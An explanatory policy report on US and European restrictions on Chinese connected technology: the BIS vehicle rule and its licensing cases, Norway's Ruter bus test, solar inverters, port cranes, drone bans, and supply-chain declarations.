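In January 2025 BIS, which also runs US export controls, restricted Chinese and Russian technology in cars sold in the United States. The rule, in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), applies to two systems. A vehicle connectivity system handles radio communication above 450 megahertz, such as through a mobile modem, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a satellite link. An automated driving system can do all the driving for a sustained period, even if only on certain roads.

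The rule covers both hardware and software for connectivity, but only software for automated driving. It excludes equipment that only senses the surroundings, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so an American self-driving car can still use a Chinese lidar. It also excludes satellite navigation receivers, which transmit nothing. Lane-keeping software that a driver supervises does not count as an automated driving system, because it does only part of the driving.

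A supplier counts as Chinese if it is incorporated in China or has its headquarters or main place of business there. A company based elsewhere also counts if Chinese owners can decide important matters, whether through a majority or dominant minority of the votes or through board seats. Employing Chinese citizens does not by itself make a company count as Chinese. Carmakers under Chinese control face a stricter ban and can't sell a car containing any of the covered technology, even if all of it comes from American suppliers.

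| Restriction | Starts with |
|---|---|
| Chinese or Russian software for connectivity or automated driving | Model year 2027 |
| Connected cars from manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 |
| Chinese or Russian communication hardware | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts not tied to a model year |

The rule excludes vehicles above 4,536 kilograms, including nearly all city buses and heavy lorries. BIS said it left out commercial vehicles at that stage because their supply chain was too complex, although it considered the threat from them acute.

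### Volvo, Polestar and Ford

Carmakers can ask BIS for permission to make a sale the rule would otherwise forbid. The agency normally decides within 90 days and does not publish its decisions, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies.

Volvo Cars, which sold 121,600 cars in the United States in 2025, received permission in May 2026 to keep selling connected vehicles there, according to Malay Mail (2026). China's Geely owns a majority of the company. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Volvo Cars wins US approval to keep selling connected vehicles* reports that Volvo's talks with officials had covered its governance, technology and data security. A month later, BIS refused permission to Polestar, an electric-car maker that Geely also controls, according to Mannes and Shepardson's *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban*. Polestar builds one of its models in South Carolina.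 Electrek's *Polestar barred from US over the Chinese connected vehicle rule* calls the refusal a dangerous precedent. BIS may have had good grounds for treating the two companies differently, but without published reasons, other carmakers can't learn what they would have to change.

American companies need permission too. Ford says it needs approval because it installs the software for its Lincoln Nautilus at a factory in China, although it develops that software in the United States. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that General Motors has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027, and will move production of its Buick Envision from China to Kansas in 2028. The tyre maker Pirelli feared a ban on one of its products because it had a large Chinese shareholder, so the Italian government limited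 the number of directors the shareholder could appoint.

Congress may replace the rule with a broader law, the Connected Vehicle Security Act. A Senate committee approved a version in July (Roll Call, *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted it narrowed (Li, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, 2026). One difficulty was that the bill's ownership thresholds could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, 2026).

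In early December the bill's House and Senate sponsors announced a deal in principle. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* reports that the House text would ban vehicles primarily designed or made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from 1 January 2027. It would also cover some electronics in electric-car batteries. Fines would be at least $1.5 million, or five times the value of the transaction if that is more. The restrictions would expire after 15 years unless the commerce secretary certified that national security still required them. The bill was not yet law on 4 December, but the House could vote on it in the week of 7 December.

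### Two buses inside a mountain

The best public test of remote access to a Chinese vehicle comes from Norway. In the summer of 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, had specialists check whether anyone could use two electric buses for surveillance or interfere with them from a distance. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from VDL in the Netherlands. The specialists examined the buses inside a mountain, where outside radio signals could not reach them.

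Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. The same connection gave the manufacturer access to the battery and power supply control system, so in theory the manufacturer could stop the bus or leave it unable to run. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely. The specialists also found security flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider fixed them.

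Ruter found no way for outsiders to watch passengers through the buses' cameras, which had no internet connection. It also said nobody could drive the buses remotely. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) reports that the Danish operator Movia knew of no case of anyone deactivating a bus.

RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, says Ruter concluded that the buses posed a national security risk, which goes further than Ruter's own account. Yutong says that it updates buses only with the operator's approval, and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). Both companies could be right, since Ruter tested what the connection could reach and Yutong described how it uses the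 connection. The connection's reach matters more for a buyer worried about a future conflict.

Ruter's comparison is much weaker evidence that Chinese buses are more dangerous than European ones, because it tested only one bus of each make, and the buses differed in age and design as well as origin. A new European bus with remote updates might have given its maker the same access. Movia says the Norwegian advisers called this a problem for all vehicles with such electronics, and a later Danish review found no documented security gap specific to China, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

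Ruter kept its fleet of more than 100 Yutong buses. All outside contact with a bus's critical systems went through one connection, so Ruter could isolate those systems fairly easily. It began developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals, so that staff could examine an update before it reached the bus. It also announced stricter requirements for future purchases.

Some commentators then suggested removing the SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, reply that Ruter's test never demonstrated this. The specialists had only proposed disconnecting the whole communication module, and Norwegian researchers planned to test such measures in autumn 2026. A vehicle can also communicate by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, or through an electronic SIM hidden on a circuit board. Tjomsland works on the research project studying the buses.

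The Norwegian government has since proposed letting public buyers waive a zero-emission requirement for security reasons (Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026)). That would widen the choice of suppliers, but Breivik and Tjomsland point out that modern diesel buses also depend on software.

England has just over 600 Yutong buses, about 12 per cent of its electric buses and 2 per cent of all its buses. The British government considers the risk they pose under control because mechanics install the software updates in workshops, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). This lets the operator decide when the software changes, but a mechanic installing an encrypted update still has to trust whoever wrote it.

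### Solar inverters and port cranes

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Many inverters have an internet connection for maintenance, which grid companies protect with firewalls. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found communication devices not listed in the product documents, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Such a radio could bypass a firewall. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, did not identify the manufacturers and could not determine how many devices the experts had found.

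Nobody has publicly shown that China used these radios to attack a grid. But in a documented case from November 2024, somebody in China remotely switched off inverters in the United States and elsewhere. The incident was tied to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. Owners can therefore lose the use of their equipment through remote access even when no government is involved.

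One household inverter hardly matters to a power grid, but a manufacturer may be able to access very many at once. By industry estimates, more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity is connected through Chinese-made inverters. The continental European grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, about 1.5 per cent of that capacity at full output. Lithuania has therefore restricted Chinese suppliers' remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations. Like Ruter, it lets owners keep the equipment but tries to remove the connection it considers a risk.

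The cranes that load container ships raised similar concerns. The Chinese company ZPMC made about 80 per cent of those in American ports. In 2024 a congressional investigation found that some of its cranes had mobile modems that were not part of the ports' contracts. Modems can have ordinary uses, such as diagnosing faults, and the American ports' association said it knew of no crane used for spying or sabotage. Unexplained modems are still a concern, because ports can't monitor connections they don't know about.

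| Machine | Documented capability | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Yutong bus | Manufacturer can reach battery and power controls | None reported |
| Solar inverter | Remote disabling, and undocumented radios according to Reuters | Disabling in November 2024, but no known attack by a state |
| ZPMC crane | Modems outside the purchase contract | None reported |

### US restrictions on foreign drones

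The US government first restricted its own drone purchases. Since 2020 the Pentagon has generally been unable to buy Chinese drones, or drones with certain Chinese parts such as flight controllers, radios and cameras. A December 2023 law extended a purchasing ban to all federal agencies, and two years later it also began restricting the use of federal grants for such drones. The Pentagon keeps a list of approved models, called Blue UAS, so that buyers do not have to check each part themselves.

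The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, then restricted the civilian market. Nearly every device with a radio needs FCC approval before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. The FCC refuses new approvals for equipment on its Covered List, and on 22 December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components, from allied countries as well as China. Models approved earlier can stay on sale, and owners can keep flying them. In January 2026 the FCC exempted Blue UAS models and products with enough American content, initially until 1 January 2027.

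These measures reduce choice gradually. Shops can still sell older DJI drones, but a new foreign model needs an exemption. Replacing drones that agencies already own is a more immediate expense. When Florida stopped its public agencies from flying Chinese drones in 2023, it grounded equipment worth an estimated $200 million and set aside $25 million for replacements, enough to replace only one in eight even if approved drones had cost the same.

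Manufacturers pay more too, since controllers that meet the American rules cost more than twice as much as Chinese ones. Protected demand may lead American factories to expand and eventually lower their prices, but until then police forces and farmers pay more or fly their drones less.

The FCC's list of critical components includes motors and batteries because the country depends on imports for them. China cut off Skydio's batteries in 2024 and could restrict motors in the same way. Fear of spying does not explain why motors are listed, since a simple motor has no radio and can't send video. A government might reasonably pay to reduce dependence on imports, but an import restriction leaves buyers short of parts until domestic factories can supply them.

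### Why governments choose the modem and the update channel

Collecting data from a machine or sending it commands from another country requires a connection. A car has thousands of parts, but only a few communicate over long distances, so restricting those is much easier than restricting every Chinese part. Ruter could plan its firewall for the same reason.

Software updates can change a machine after an inspector has approved it. A factory might deliver a harmless bus and years later send it software that prevents the motors from starting. The connected-vehicle rule partly reflects this risk. It permits software components that Chinese companies supplied before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese control maintains or alters them afterwards.

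Cutting off updates also creates risks, because manufacturers use them to fix security flaws. A vehicle that waits months for a workshop visit stays vulnerable to other attackers. Delaying an update for inspection is a reasonable compromise if the operator can understand its contents. Breivik and Tjomsland note that manufacturers encrypt their updates and treat the contents as intellectual property, so an operator may need contractual rights to inspect them.

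The modem and update channel will also give access to more functions as vehicles become more automated. Ruter compares current buses' functions to those of a 2016 car. Once software can brake, steer or limit speed, a harmful update could do more than stop the vehicle. China is making remote management compulsory in new cars with driver assistance, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026). The requirement could improve road safety in China, but carmakers that export the same designs may find it cheaper to leave remote management in the exported cars.

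### Checking where software comes from

BIS checks the origin of software mainly through the carmaker's own declaration. At least 60 days before the first import or sale of a model year, the carmaker must certify that it has investigated its supply chain and that no supplier under Chinese or Russian control designed, developed, made or supplied the covered software. BIS requires a similar declaration from importers of communication hardware.

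A company can support its declaration with a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program and where they came from. For proprietary additions, the records must identify at least the component, its author, its supplier and a timestamp. An entry might show that a German supplier delivered version 4 of a modem program on a certain date. A hardware bill of materials does the same for physical parts.

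The company does not have to send these lists with the declaration, but BIS can ask for them. It can also verify a declaration or require an outside assessment before giving special permission. Companies can face penalties for knowingly false declarations. This system costs far less than inspecting every car, but it depends on suppliers knowing where their own components came from. Before BIS finalized the rule, the suppliers' association MEMA asked whether it would apply to a single line of code, because global teams write so much of the software.

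Component lists show who supplied a part but are a poor guide to what it does, because a program from an approved company can contain a dangerous flaw and Chinese code can be harmless. A supplier that hides a radio in an inverter will also leave it off the parts list, so buyers need to open some machines and measure the signals they transmit.

A more surprising weakness is that a software update alone does not require a new declaration, although the company must correct an earlier declaration that has become misleading about origin. Requiring a declaration for every minor update would overwhelm carmakers and BIS. BIS could instead examine the updates to a random sample of car models each year.

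These records are poorly suited to trained AI models. The rule exempts open-source software if people can read and reuse all of its source code, unless a company has modified it for its own product without sharing the changes. Its definition does not mention model weights, which are not source code. A carmaker that adapted a published Chinese vision model for automated driving would be wise to ask BIS for an opinion before selling the car.

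### Which measures concern AI

Most of these restrictions would apply in the same way if AI did not exist.

| Measure | Does it depend on AI? |
|---|---|
| US rule on automated-driving software | Yes, in practice, if the software can do all of the driving |
| US rule on vehicle communications | No |
| Ruter's firewalls and delayed updates | No |
| Lithuania's limits on remote access | No |
| US purchasing bans and the FCC list for drones | No |

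The FCC's restrictions cover a foreign drone that a person flies manually, but not an American drone that recognises people automatically. The measures still affect AI indirectly, because a connection that carries maintenance data can also be used to collect training images or deliver a new model. A government concerned mainly with the AI's decisions would have to test its behaviour, which a rule about the supplier's nationality does not require.

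### Security and protectionism

The bill's supporters often defend it on economic grounds. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), its sponsors talk as much about subsidies and American jobs as about data. IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026) reports that MEMA and the main car workers' union support the bill. Companies and workers who gain from a ban may be right about the danger, but their support is poor evidence of it.

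The details of the measures help show whether they serve security or industrial policy. The vehicle rule focuses on communications and driving software and leaves most Chinese parts alone, which fits a security purpose. R Street's *Cybersecurity Score* series rated the 2024 proposal positively for security. Excluding heavy vehicles fits that purpose poorly, since disabling a fleet of buses or lorries could do more harm than disabling the same number of cars. The FCC's restriction on drones from allied countries looks more like industrial policy.

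The lack of proven attacks is a fair objection to the bans, but not a decisive one, because a government planning to disable another country's vehicles in a war would have good reason to hide the ability until then. That reasoning could justify banning almost any imported machine, however, so a ban also needs evidence about what the machine can do, how many would fail together and what a cheaper precaution would achieve. The Congressional Budget Office could not estimate what the Senate's version of the vehicle bill would cost private companies.

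For buses, cranes and large solar plants, controlling the connection is often a better first step than restricting the supplier. A professional operator can install a firewall, inspect updates and keep equipment the public has already paid for. Private car owners can do little of this, and millions of cars may receive the same update, so the case for restricting the supplier is stronger for cars. That case would be stronger if BIS published the reasons for its licensing decisions, with trade secrets removed, so that a company in Polestar's position could see which risks it had failed to address.
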